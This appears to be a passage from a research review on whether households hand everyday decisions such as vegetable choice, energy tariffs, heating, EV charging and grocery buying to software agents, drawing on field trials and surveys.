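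Most participants worried about receiving more than they could eat. Five gave, shared or swapped food with housemates, neighbours, friends or relatives. Zoe put her surplus on the table for her housemates and composted what nobody took. Four households composted food that had spoiled or that nobody wanted, while the rest put some of it in the bin. Sofia explained that they were "ignorant, or lazy to Google it". Software could deal with the ignorance by sending recipes with vegetables such as kohlrabi. Laziness is harder to deal with, because many box schemes already publish recipes and somebody still has to read them.

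### Meal kits

Later research on meal kits gives some idea of which of these findings hold elsewhere. Vos (2024) reports on four online focus groups held in early 2021 with 19 Flemish parents. Almost all had started using meal kits because they were busy. Like the vegetable box customers, they talked about the peace of mind of a full fridge, and one mother was glad that "for once the thinking is left to someone else". Many thought the kits were cheaper than doing all the shopping themselves, partly because they no longer walked past things they hadn't planned to buy.

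In the thesis, Verame expected meal kit customers to react differently to surprises because they have less control over their food than vegetable box customers. They do have less control over the quantities and the cooking method, but they don't seem to have less control over the choice of food, at least for these parents, who picked dishes from a menu. In one family, the teenagers ordered for three days at a time, always one pasta dish, one vegetarian dish and one with meat. A customer of the Sutton farm could rule out potatoes or buy extras, but the farm still decided what went into the box.

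Even with a menu, a few parents of children aged six to twelve gave up because the children found the food, with its ginger and lentils, too peculiar. Others stopped or changed supplier because the menus kept repeating. A supplier can evidently lose families by offering too much novelty or too little, and an agent that plans meals would face the same difficulty.

Vos recruited people who had used these products, so people who never wanted to use them are missing here too. Three of the 19 had used only the packs of ingredients that supermarkets sell. The interviews took place under Covid restrictions, when food delivery had extra appeal.

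Schuster, Speck and colleagues (2022), in *Do meal boxes reduce food waste from households?*, had more than 900 households in six countries weigh what they threw away after dinner, and collected reports on 8,747 dinners. Meal-kit dinners produced 38% less waste overall than dinners cooked from ordinary shopping. The researchers modelled separately whether a dinner produced any waste and how much it produced if it did. Meal kits reduced both how often people threw away food left in pots and pans and how much of it they threw away. Kits also reduced the amount of ingredients discarded during cooking, but people discarded at least some ingredients more often with a kit, and they also left food on their plates more often.

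The pattern makes sense because a household can't cook five portions of rice from a box that contains two. Measured portions don't help when a child won't eat lentils or a dish is new to the household. The saving probably wouldn't extend to vegetable boxes, because the farm doesn't measure their contents for particular meals. An agent that ordered exact quantities for planned dinners might achieve some of it, provided the shop sells carrots individually and not only by the bag.

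Three of the study's researchers worked for HelloFresh, which also sent out the invitations, and the participants were regular HelloFresh customers who received free boxes. But the same households reported on several dinners each, so the result is harder to explain by tidier people choosing meal kits. The study also left out food that spoiled in the fridge before anyone used it in a dinner, and ordinary shopping probably produces more of that waste. People tend to underreport their waste, though weighing it should have helped.

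Schuster and colleagues also cite interviews and ethnographic studies in which meal kits made planning less stressful but fitted badly into people's routines, because a box is difficult to adjust when something unexpected happens. Daphne's problem therefore also occurs with a service that supplies every ingredient. Of Verame and colleagues' three findings, the need for the food to fit the rest of the week has the best support from other studies. The appeal of surprise has some support, since the Flemish parents also enjoyed new flavours, but they had generally seen the menu first.

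### From a farm to an agent

Verame and colleagues acknowledge that their participants handed the choice to people, not software, and that the farm used no sensor data from participants' homes. Meal-kit studies don't provide the missing evidence, because a company that writes one menu for thousands of customers isn't deciding for any one of them. The Verame study also had a small sample. Ten of the eleven participants were women, and each participant was the person mainly responsible for food at home. The study includes their husbands, children and housemates only through the participants' accounts.

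The farm needed to know almost nothing about its customers because they did the rest of the work themselves. An agent that fills the whole basket needs to know much more. Hyland, Crabtree and colleagues, in *What do you want for dinner?*, watched eight households in England and Wales write their lists and do their shopping. When "beans" was on the list, the family knew exactly which brand and how many tins to buy, but an outsider would have learned very little from the word. One couple found they were out of coffee because a visitor had finished it the day before. Their daughter had gone off her usual cereal because the makers had "done something" to it. A record of past orders would not have shown either change in time.

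The agent could ask what the family meant by "beans", and then by "bread", which the farm never had to do. But these questions would be like those in Garfinkel's flat-tyre exercise, and might irritate the family in the same way.

An assistant that knows more about a household could also take away the unfamiliar vegetables that people liked getting. Emily joined the scheme to get vegetables she would not have bought, and a farm that knew nothing of her habits could provide them without trying. An assistant that relies on past orders, as Instacart's does, will tend to offer her more of what she already eats unless its designers prevent it. If it does add a kohlrabi, she may not know whether it was a seasonal bargain, an attempt at variety, an advertisement or a mistake.

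*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* offers some newer support for the idea that people weigh up reasons before they delegate. In its survey, people who expected an AI agent to save them money were more willing to hand tasks over, and people who feared losing personal fulfilment were less willing. This fits with Tanya's arithmetic at the Co-op and Daphne's pleasure in cooking, although saying what one would delegate is very different from living with the results. Food is also a demanding case because someone has to use up the vegetables an agent picks, whereas an electricity tariff leaves no such work.

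Some box schemes already let customers choose the contents in 2018. Oddbox's *As odd as you are*, a web page for a British scheme that sells produce at risk of going to waste, promises that every week is different and that "you get to pick what you rescue". Advertising is weak evidence of what customers do, but an agent could easily copy the arrangement. The day before the weekly shop, it could suggest two or three unfamiliar vegetables, with a reason and a recipe for each, and buy none of them in a week when nobody has time to cook.

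## Will people let an agent choose their energy tariff?

Electricity is the same whichever tariff a household is on, so a bad choice of tariff costs only money. Alan and colleagues tested whether people would let software make that choice. Their Tariff Agent forecast how much electricity a home would use the next day and calculated which tariff would be cheapest. Twenty-two people used it in two trials. Nine let it switch tariffs by itself, but nobody chose the setting that would have switched tariffs without sending them a message.

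### How the agent picked a tariff

When the researchers planned the trials, changing energy supplier in Britain took about 17 days. That was too slow for a short study, so they invented a market in which a household could pick a new tariff every day for the following day. Participants' real contracts and bills did not change. To make the choice matter, the researchers gave each person an online budget, £30 in the first trial and £80 in the second. Each day they deducted what the household's actual electricity use would have cost on its chosen tariff, and at the end they paid out whatever remained as a shopping voucher.

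A sensor on the mains cable measured how much electricity the home used. The agent assumed that tomorrow's use would match that of the last complete day. On a Sunday it used Saturday's figure, so someone who ran three loads of washing on Saturday got a high forecast for Monday. The researchers chose this simple rule because they expected people to understand it more easily, and because more sophisticated methods had also done badly at predicting a single home's use a day ahead. Users could correct the forecast on a website and see how the estimated cost of each tariff changed.

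The first trial had four tariffs. One charged a standard 15p per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills. The other three came from imaginary suppliers that bought wind power a day in advance. They charged a low rate for electricity that the wind covered and a high rate for the rest. If a home uses *c* kWh and the wind covers up to *w* kWh, the cost, as Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2014), in *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching*, define it, is:

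cost = min(*c*, *w*) × low rate + max(0, *c* − *w*) × high rate

For a home that uses 10 kWh a day, this gives:

| Tariff | Rate per kWh (low / high) | Cost if wind covers 6 kWh | Cost if wind covers 2 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15p | 150p | 150p |
| Wind A | 3p / 23p | 110p | 190p |
| Wind B | 8p / 18p | 120p | 160p |
| Wind C | 10p / 16p | 124p | 148p |

Suppose the forecast is for 6 kWh of wind power, and the agent picks tariff A, which should save 40p compared with the standard rate. That is a sensible choice given the forecast, but if the wind drops and covers only 2 kWh, tariff A becomes the most expensive of the four. The household pays 190p, which is 40p more than the standard rate and 42p more than tariff C.

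The three wind tariffs cost the same, 13p per kWh, when wind covers half of what the home uses. A is the cheapest when wind covers more than half, and C is the cheapest when it covers between a sixth and a half. Below a sixth, the standard rate is the cheapest. B is never the cheapest and makes sense only as a compromise between A and C.

The agent always picked the tariff with the lowest predicted cost and ignored how wrong the prediction might be. With a forecast of 5.1 kWh of wind, it would have chosen A over C to save 1.4p, at the risk of paying 42p more if only 2 kWh arrived. A cautious person would take C, so someone who turned down the agent's suggestion might have trusted its arithmetic but disliked the risk. Three people stayed on the standard rate throughout the first trial, mainly because they thought the wind tariffs were risky.

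A household's plans could also make the chosen tariff the wrong one. Ender, a law student, thought it made no sense to take a risky tariff on a day when he was doing his washing, because he knew he would use more electricity than the day before. The figures support him. If wind covers 6 kWh and the washing adds 3 kWh to the usual 10, tariff C costs 172p and tariff A costs 179p.

### What people chose

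Everyone started on the suggestion-only setting.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
| Length | 14 days | 42 days |
| Used the semi-autonomous setting | 5 | 4 |
| Used the fully autonomous setting | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestions sent by text | 15 | 139 |
| Accepted by text | 66% | 38% |
| Average voucher | £16.55 | £43.30 |

The five people who tried the semi-autonomous setting in the first trial used it for a combined 29 of a possible 70 days, and two later went back to suggestions only. The logs for each user show that four of the five also corrected the agent's forecasts, and Ender did so ten times. Maria, a researcher, lowered the forecast for a weekend away and raised it for a Saturday when she would be at home doing laundry, while leaving the switching to the agent.

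The researchers removed wind tariffs from the second trial. Some people had stuck with them because they seemed greener, even when the agent suggested something cheaper. The replacements, which Alan, Costanza and colleagues describe in *Managing Energy Tariffs with Agents*, were eight tariffs that each combined a daily charge with a price per unit. For example, a tariff of 10p a day plus 20p per kWh would be cheaper than one of 60p a day plus 10p per kWh for a home that uses less than 5 kWh a day, and more expensive for a home that uses more. Only the household's own behaviour was left to predict, but that was still hard. Adam, a priest, had so many unexpected visitors that he thought they must "test the patience of this program".

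The agent identified the cheapest tariff 65% of the time. The tariffs people ended up on, after their changes and refusals, were the cheapest 61% of the time, so overruling the agent did not help on average. Correcting its forecast may have helped. Users did this 110 times and got the right tariff 85 times (77%). They presumably made corrections when they knew something unusual was coming, and the agent alone would probably have done worse than its average on those days. But not everyone thought corrections were worth the effort. Stewart, a software consultant, reckoned that the agent was wrong every other day and that he would probably make the same mistakes himself.

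The fall in acceptance from 66% to 38% may not reflect growing distrust, because the two figures are not really comparable. The first is based on only 15 texts. In the second trial, people also changed tariff on the website 59 times. In 49 of those cases, they picked the tariff the agent was recommending there, early enough in the day that it never sent a text. If those 49 count as accepted suggestions, the second trial's acceptance rate rises to about 54%.

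### The text message nobody gave up

Nine people were willing to let the agent switch their tariff, at least for a while, but they wanted to know about it. This doesn't show that people won't accept full autonomy in the home, because the trials' semi-autonomous and fully autonomous settings differed mainly in whether the agent sent a text after a switch.

Their explanations fit this reading. Greta, a human resources manager, said, "I want to basically know what is happening." Louisa was too busy for another task but liked getting the confirmation because it made her feel in control. Maria also found the text useful as a reminder to check whether the next day would be unusual.

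Full autonomy also offered users little in return. They would still have received the daily reports, and would have been spared only a short text on days when the tariff changed. Few people would give up that warning to save a few seconds of reading. A better test would run for a year, long enough for the messages to become a nuisance, and offer a monthly summary as the alternative. Greta thought she would eventually want weekly reports. The researchers added that option for the second trial, but all twelve participants kept the daily reports.

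That may mean they liked daily reports, or only that daily was the default. It is also unclear why 13 people never left the suggestion-only setting. The researchers made it the default because it demanded the most from users and they wanted to see whether people would move to something easier. Some clearly preferred it, such as Evelyn, who was retired and said she would never let the agent select automatically because she might not agree with it. Others may never have touched the setting. *Managing Energy Tariffs with Agents* cites an estimate that 40% to 60% of British customers tend to stay on the same tariff, and people who don't change their tariff may not change their software settings either. Starting a random half of the users on the semi-autonomous setting would help to separate preference from inertia. If most of them stayed there too, inertia would be the more likely explanation.

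### "It is my mistake"

In the second trial, the agent got the tariff wrong about one day in three. When the researchers asked about these mistakes, most participants blamed themselves. Lucy, an estate manager, said, "It is my mistake because I have not informed the system". Gerard, who worked in media production, thought it was always his fault and began to trust the machine more than himself.

Alan and colleagues attribute this to flexible autonomy, which left people feeling in control and therefore responsible. Earlier work by Stout, Dennis and Wells had suggested instead that people see delegating to software as a way to shift blame.

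The explanation is plausible, but neither trial had a comparison group without that flexibility. The stakes were also small, a university ran the system, and only the user could have known that friends were coming to dinner. Any of these might make people more forgiving.

The participants were arguably too forgiving of the agent. Lucy and Arthur, another retired participant, both believed that it was gradually learning their habits, when it was only copying the last complete day. A forecast that accounted for the day of the week might have avoided some of the errors people blamed themselves for. If customers blame themselves this readily, a company could sell a poor agent for a long time and receive few complaints.

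This goodwill did not extend to energy companies, which everyone in the first trial said they distrusted. In the second trial, the researchers asked who would own such an agent if it were real. Nobody said that ownership didn't matter, and many people wanted the government or an independent body to provide the agent. Evelyn wanted "somebody who has got no vested interest in what tariff it is". Gerard could only imagine power companies providing one but would have preferred the government.

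### Laundry, heating and a visiting daughter

Gonca, a student, once saw the agent's text too late to meet the nine o'clock deadline for changing the next day's tariff. The tariff didn't suit a day of heavy use, so she put off her laundry. An agent meant to adapt to a household can also lead people to change their routines to suit its choices.

In *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, an earlier trial from the same research group, Costanza, Fischer and colleagues asked ten households to book their washes in advance for at least a month, under an imaginary electricity price that changed every 15 minutes. An agent charged a simulated battery when power was cheap, for later washes to use. If the price of a booked wash rose too far, the agent sent an alert, and some alerts let the user move the wash to a cheaper time by replying "GO". The households made 155 bookings, and nobody used this option.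 Oscar, a student, wanted to compare the times himself, though he thought he might have left it to the planner eventually.

Meanwhile, the same agent was deciding every 15 minutes whether to charge the battery. It never asked permission, and most participants were barely aware of it. Charging a battery requires nothing of anyone, but when a wash finishes, somebody needs to be home to hang it out, preferably on a dry day. Jane, who did the washing for a family of three, passed up good drying weather for her curtains because the price was high, without knowing whether the weather would last.

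Letting an agent control the heating goes further than letting it choose a tariff, because people feel the result. *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) tested thermostats in 30 British homes that adjusted the target temperature as an experimental energy price changed every half hour. In one of the three designs, users set the temperature for each price level by hand, and in the other two, the software learned it from their adjustments. All three controlled the home's real heating and acted without asking. Everyone the researchers interviewed was happy with that, although one man said it should be "very straightforward for me to override".

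Users could override the agent with a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour whatever the price. Over the month, they pressed it between 7 and 18 times on average, depending on the design. Sometimes they were cold, and sometimes they had noticed that the price was low and wanted extra heat, so an override didn't always mean the agent had made a mistake.

The agent still made mistakes, partly because the learning designs linked temperature only to price, not to the time of day or whether anyone was home. One woman recalled coming home to an overheated house and thinking, "Hell no. It's too hot!" She guessed correctly that the thermostat had learned to heat the house at that price.

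Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, found a related problem in a product people had bought themselves. They interviewed 23 people from 19 American households with the first version of the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the thermostat treated the change as a new habit. He had been pleased with it six months earlier but was now thinking of removing it. Another household had already given up on theirs.

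Most of the owners were still satisfied overall, mainly because the Nest was much easier to use than their old thermostats. They were less impressed by its learning. They were also mostly men interested in technology, who might put up with more than the average household. People hesitate to correct an agent that learns from every correction. The boost button in the British heating trial avoided the daughter problem because the software did not learn from it.

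### Real switching services

Commercial services have offered something close to what Tariff Agent simulated. Which? (2017), the British consumers' association, said these services compared prices according to a customer's preferences, switched the customer with permission, and kept checking for a better deal. One of them, Switchcraft, explains that it is free to customers because suppliers pay it a commission (*We've helped people save millions on their bills*).

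Automatic switching services were once popular but have declined, particularly since energy costs surged in 2021, according to Energy Live News (2024). The outlet also covered a report to Ofgem, the British energy regulator, in which the supplier Octopus Energy estimated that automatic switching might have put as many as 20,000 people that year on more expensive tariffs than they would have got by going straight to a supplier. Many had not realised they were enrolled, and some found out only when they were notified of a new direct debit. In the case that Octopus investigated, the new deal cost £90 more.

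Octopus loses customers when these services move them elsewhere, so its estimate needs some caution, and Ofgem said only that it was considering the findings. But these customers had roughly the arrangement that everyone in the Tariff Agent trials avoided, a switch without notice. They also lacked the daily report that showed Tariff Agent's users what they had saved or lost. Without that comparison, someone can stay on a bad tariff for a year and believe that the service is working.

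In its *response to Ofgem's Call for Input on the Third-Party Intermediaries market review* (2026), Which? asked the regulator to find out whether people who use automatic switching understand how the service makes decisions for them. It also wants these users to have free access to an independent body that settles disputes. Which? acknowledges that it runs its own price comparison site.

The technical problem has also become harder since the trials. Many newer tariffs charge different prices at different times of day, so an agent has to predict when a household will use electricity as well as how much. Which? points out that suppliers have no standard format for publishing these tariffs. Many customers don't know what kind of tariff they are on, and the name stored in their smart meter is often out of date, so an agent may not have the current price it needs to compare tariffs, however good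 its forecasts are.

### Letting software charge the car

Most of the recent evidence concerns managed charging, a narrower job in which the household picks the tariff and software decides when to charge its electric car. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), a consultancy report on a trial in Washington State, describes the usual arrangement. The software moves charging to cheaper hours but makes sure the battery reaches the level the driver wants by the time they need the car, and the driver can override it.

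In the largest test, reported in *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues studied a British tariff called Intelligent Octopus Go for more than a year, offering randomly assigned payments to encourage people to join. Households on the tariff used 42% less electricity at peak hours, and all of that demand moved to other times. *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling* (2026) puts the annual savings in the trial at £343 to £650 compared with a standard flat tariff.

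Drivers rarely interfered with the software. Transport and Energy (2025) reports that it controlled the timing of 97.7% of the electricity consumption and that more than half of the households never used the manual override. Of the customers who switched to the tariff, 85% were still on it after twelve months. *AI in Charge* found similar override behaviour in the United States, Germany and Spain.

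This seems very different from the Tariff Agent trials, where most people never let the agent act alone. One reason is that charging times are flexible. A car that comes home at six in the evening, leaves at eight in the morning and needs four hours of charging has ten hours to spare, and its owner is asleep for most of them. Nobody has to hang out washing or sit in a cold room. The driver has also already made the most important decision, how far the car must be able to go tomorrow. The arrangement resembles the simulated battery in the laundry trial, except that real money is involved.

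A low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that drivers approve, because overriding takes effort and some drivers may not know they can do it. Close to half of the households overrode the software at some point, although they did so for very little of their electricity. The share of electricity also doesn't show how important each override was, since an urgent drive to hospital would count no more than a trip to the shops.

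Inertia may also have helped here. Participants told the researchers that they were unlikely to leave a well-designed default that was convenient and saved them money. Households that did nothing in the Tariff Agent trials kept approving each switch by hand, while those that do nothing on the charging tariff leave the software in charge. This difference alone could explain some of the gap between the two results. It matters in practice because, according to Which?, the British government is considering whether to put households that receive public help to buy low-carbon technology on time-of-use tariffs by default.

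Grid operators have their own reason to prefer software to price signals, though drivers would not notice the benefit. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested both in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada. Cheaper night-time charging gave drivers a reason to plug in at the same hour. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) summarises the results for the 202 car owners: the discount more than doubled the overloads on simulated neighbourhood transformers, and managed charging halved them.

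All of these figures describe people who had agreed to take part. The British trial reached beyond enthusiasts, since none of its participants had been on a smart tariff before, but the 85% retention figure covers only those who joined. To learn how many households would accept such an arrangement, researchers have to offer it to a random sample of everyone eligible and count those who ignore the offer. *Electric vehicle managed charging experiment*, a randomised trial with the Californian utility Peninsula Clean Energy, addresses the same question by estimating how large a financial incentive car owners need to let a utility manage their charging.

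## Which decisions do people hand over, and which do they keep?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers a much wider range of decisions than choosing vegetables, picking a tariff and charging a car. The study surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks, from finding a recipe to coping with stress. On average, people wanted AI to do "a moderate amount" of a household task. They wanted it to do more of their travel arrangements and less of any task involving their mental health.

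### From booking flights to coping with stress

Each participant rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. Participants were told to suppose that AI could do the whole task, then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

| Area of life | Example of a task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
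| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding a recipe | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Drafting a story | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Coping with stress | 1.51 |

Answers varied considerably around the averages. In personal finance, 17% of answers were to give AI the entire task and 19% were to give it nothing. Even in mental health, where almost a third of answers were "none", one in ten was "the entire amount".

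All the participants had used AI before, 62% viewed it positively, and more than half used a language model at least daily. The general public would probably give lower scores, so the ranking of the areas is more informative than the scores.

The household score doesn't include buying groceries. It covers five tasks: finding or creating recipes, adjusting the lighting and heating, planning minor repairs, checking for dangers such as gas leaks, and finding something to watch or listen to. In most of these, AI would only provide information or monitor the home. Only adjusting the lighting and heating clearly changes something in the home. Someone might be happy to let AI check for gas leaks but still want to choose the film. Only about 58 people rated each task, too few for the researchers to compare the five reliably.

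### Trust, savings and a duller life

Trust in the agent had by far the strongest link with wanting more automation. In a regression model with the other answers held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points on the automation score. For two people who differ by two points of trust but otherwise answer the same, the model predicts automation scores almost a full point apart, roughly the difference between wanting AI to do "a moderate amount" and "a lot".

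Expected savings mattered much less. People who expected AI to save them a great deal of money scored about 0.3 points higher than those who expected no savings. People who had already used AI for the task scored 0.16 points higher than those who had not.

People who were extremely worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling scored about 0.3 points lower than people who were not worried at all, an effect about as large as that of savings but in the opposite direction. This is an average across tasks, including some that few people do for pleasure, such as filing expense claims and chasing lost luggage. The worry could matter far more for cooking, but the researchers did not test whether its effect varied between areas of life.

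Concern about privacy made almost no difference once the model accounted for the other answers. Privacy may still affect what people delegate. If someone trusts an agent less because of what it might do with their data, that effect won't show up in a model that holds trust constant.

The survey also can't show that raising people's trust would make them delegate more, because the researchers only recorded opinions and didn't try to change them. Everyone answered the automation question early and the trust question much later, so people who had said that AI should do "a lot" of a task may have reported trusting it just to be consistent. Similarly, trying AI may have made people want more of it, or the keenest people may have tried it first.

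### Who has the last word

The researchers conclude that people often favour bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps approval or the final decision. One participant wanted an agent that arranges appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Few others wrote anything so definite. The researchers sorted 2,156 written answers about how AI should do a task, and an answer could fall into several categories:

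| What the answer asked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Help or collaboration | 66.2% |
| AI to carry out the task itself | 48.0% |
| Both of these | 25.6% |
| Review, approval, override or the final say | 8.8% |

The 8.8% probably understates how many people want final approval, because the question did not mention it and some people may have taken it for granted.

The 66.2% of answers that asked for help or collaboration don't show how many people wanted to keep the decision, because "help me" can mean "leave the decision to me" or be a polite way of saying "do it". One participant wrote "Help me schedule and show me why", which doesn't specify who confirms the appointment. In another 22% of the answers, people asked AI to carry out the task without asking for help or collaboration, and some of them may have been content to let it finish the job.

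The ratings somewhat support bounded autonomy. On a five-point scale, people trusted a human-AI team (3.43) more than AI alone (3.02). They also thought tasks needed a fair amount of collaboration, but the survey asked how much would be "needed for successful completion", so someone could answer "considerable" because they doubted the software's competence and still want to be rid of the task.

Only people who wanted AI to do at least part of a task saw the written question, and one researcher sorted most of the answers. The answers fit a widespread wish for bounded autonomy but don't establish one. Asking people directly whether they would want to approve each purchase, booking or change would have been a better test.

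### A robot for the plants and the medicine

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked about control more directly. They showed 21 people a video of a household robot and described four versions of it. Participants then rated how much they would feel in control of each one, with questions about matters such as decision-making, predictability and responsibility. The researchers' model gives these ratings:

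| Version of the robot | Acts on its own? | Sense of control (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration | Yes | 2.5 |
| It follows the manufacturer's program | Yes | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | No | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

Involving an outsider reduced people's sense of control more than letting the robot act alone did. People seem to mind autonomy less when the machine is carrying out their instructions. A family might feel the same about a shopping agent that follows rules the family wrote.

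However, the two autonomous robots differed in more than the teaching. Only the robot that the user taught came with a controller for taking over, and only the manufacturer's version could start chores that nobody had asked for. Either difference might explain part of the gap, and the override may have mattered as much as the teaching.

Participants also ranked the four versions for particular jobs. They mostly preferred the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or bringing the user's medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's version last.

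Feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother fell between these extremes in risk, and the most common first choice was again to operate the robot personally. People disagreed about the second choice. Some preferred a professional to an autonomous robot because they wanted a human involved, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. Another thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person controlled the robot. The board game is mostly a way to keep her company, which an autonomous robot would not do even if it played well.

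All 21 participants were under 35, 18 were women, and the researchers recruited them at one American university. They judged descriptions of a robot they had never lived with.

### Three conditions for delegating

Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that delegation works best when users can state their preferences in advance, software can check the outcome against objective criteria, and the risk is low because a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none.

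As the conditions weaken, the agent should do less, for example by drawing up a shortlist for a person to choose from, or only filtering out unsuitable options. The researchers work at Spotify, which recommends music to its users, and they offer the rule as a position to debate, without any data.

Their own examples don't quite follow it. They give a family health-insurance plan and a morning briefing on AI policy the same middling ratings for preferences and checkable outcomes. The insurance plan has higher stakes, which should make it less suitable for delegation, but they rate it more suitable. They also give "What should I watch tonight?" and "A dress for a summer wedding" identical ratings on all three factors, then judge the dress less suitable. Something else seems to influence these judgements, perhaps how personal the choice is.

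The rule is still useful for thinking about groceries. Here is how it might apply to four purchases:

| Purchase | Can the household say what it wants? | Can software check the result? | Cost of a mistake | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | Yes | Yes, by brand, size and price | Low | The agent buys it |
| Fresh fruit | Partly | Price and weight, but not taste | Low | The agent suggests and a person chooses |
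| Baby food | Usually | Mostly, from the label | Potentially high | The agent prepares the order and a person approves it |
| Birthday dinner | Often only after seeing some ideas | No | Moderate, and nobody can repeat the day | A person decides |

Toilet paper should be the easiest of the four to hand over, yet few people say they would do it. Gartner (2026), which advises marketers, surveyed 322 American consumers in January. The share who would let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, in low-stakes categories such as household supplies and personal care. For household supplies, 31% would let AI narrow the choices. The rule may identify purchases an agent can handle, but it is little help in predicting how many people will want one to.

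The rule looks too cautious for fresh fruit. The vegetable box customers let a farm choose their produce, and several enjoyed not knowing what would come. An agent can't taste a pear, and a customer may not know in advance whether they want pears or plums, but low stakes may be enough for delegation when the household is willing to eat the result. If people want to be surprised, their vague preferences become a reason to delegate.

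Buying baby food involves two decisions, whether to reorder the family's usual product and what to buy if the shop has none. An agent can easily handle the reordering, and running out may be a bigger danger than a wrong order. Choosing a replacement is much riskier, particularly for a baby with an allergy. A parent could therefore let the agent reorder but forbid substitutes.

The birthday dinner does not meet the first two conditions, and agents may also be bad at planning it. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports a field study and a controlled experiment in which agents based on language models pushed people's choices towards conventional options and narrowed the range they explored. The field study used real choices by 1,000 Facebook users and included both personalised and generic agents. This tendency is a drawback when the aim is to please one particular person. An agent could still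 order the ingredients once somebody had chosen the menu.

### Keeping a task for its own sake

The three conditions also leave out enjoyment. *Talk to my AI agent*, a report from the consultancy Accenture (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), argues that people delegate what feels like a hassle and keep choices that carry personal meaning, sometimes because they enjoy the search itself. Someone might let an agent restock the groceries but keep their weekly trip to the farmers' market.

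This would explain why a decision's difficulty is a poor guide to whether people hand it over. In Accenture's survey, people were most open to delegating recurring services (insurance, phone contracts and utilities), ahead of groceries. Insurance is complicated and a bad policy can be ruinous, but hardly anyone enjoys shopping for it. Perhaps that also explains how Abdollahpouri and colleagues rated the health plan.

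Travel ranked highest for delegation in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, but Accenture found that openness to delegating travel purchases fell steeply as the agent gained autonomy. The results may differ because the surveys asked about different tasks. The first included packing lists, commuting routes and lost luggage, while Accenture asked about buying flights and hotel stays. One Accenture interviewee in Hong Kong was happy to let an agent buy detergent, rice and even plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room and airline seat personally because "the little details matter".

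An outsider can't easily tell which decisions a person finds a hassle and which they find meaningful. Accenture's report illustrates the future with Arlo, a fictional Londoner whose agent helps organise a surprise birthday dinner for someone called Sarah, adds a Bordeaux she liked to the grocery order and suggests a ceramics workshop as a gift, which Arlo approves between meetings. Some people would be grateful for that help, and others would feel that the agent had given the present. A survey with a single category for "gifts" can't distinguish the two groups.

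### What grocery surveys ask

Three surveys from 2026 are often the closest thing to evidence on groceries, and all three come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Firms that sell advice about a change tend to benefit when it looks large and imminent. Accenture advises brands and retailers on selling through agents. EY's *What's really on AI's shopping list?* reports a survey in New Zealand and ends with advice for retailers, who are potential EY clients. Appinio, a market research company, published *The Great Split* (2026) with commentary by Paul Accornero, who advises firms on the subject and has a book about it due in 2027.

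| Survey | People | What it asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 1,000 in New Zealand | Whether they expect AI to manage most or all of their grocery shopping within 12 months | 12% |
| Appinio | 2,000 in the US and UK | Whether they trust an agent to shop for them | 30% US, 26% UK |
| Appinio | The same | Whether they would trust it "to replace your preferred brand with an alternative without your prior approval" | 49% US, 51% UK |
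| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 in 16 countries | Whether they would let an agent choose a purchase within set limits, then approve it | 32% |
| Wright and colleagues | The same | Whether they would let an agent choose and buy within set limits | 9% |

Only the quoted words come from a printed question. The other rows follow the companies' own descriptions. Accenture's two figures cover purchases of all kinds.

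EY's 12% measures what people expect, which may not be what they want. The article also claims, plausibly but without figures, that AI can buy "the biscuits before the baby food". Shoppers wanted an average saving of 37% before letting AI influence a large shop, a figure that EY itself thinks may reflect hype. More than half worried that AI would encourage them to spend more than they needed to.

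Appinio's results seem contradictory, since far more people would accept a change of brand they hadn't approved than would trust an agent to shop. Perhaps a swap sounds minor and familiar because supermarkets already make substitutions. Many people may also have had no settled opinion, since 36% of American and 44% of British participants had never heard of agentic AI for groceries before the survey. The most common worry, shared by about 39% in each country, was getting the wrong items.

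In Accenture's survey, 74% of respondents would have an agent carry out a specific instruction, such as renewing a subscription or returning shoes, but only 32% would let it choose for them, and 9% would let it also make the purchase. Research published by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, similarly found that people are less willing to use agents for personal finance as the agents' autonomy increases.

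Accenture also asked about each step of a purchase, with answers ranging from handling it personally to "Personal AI agent handles completely, no need for me to be involved". People were most willing to let an agent act alone when finding deals and dealing with problems after a purchase, and least willing when paying. The report opens with the finding that 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but this may reflect low trust in their friend's shopping rather than high trust in agents.

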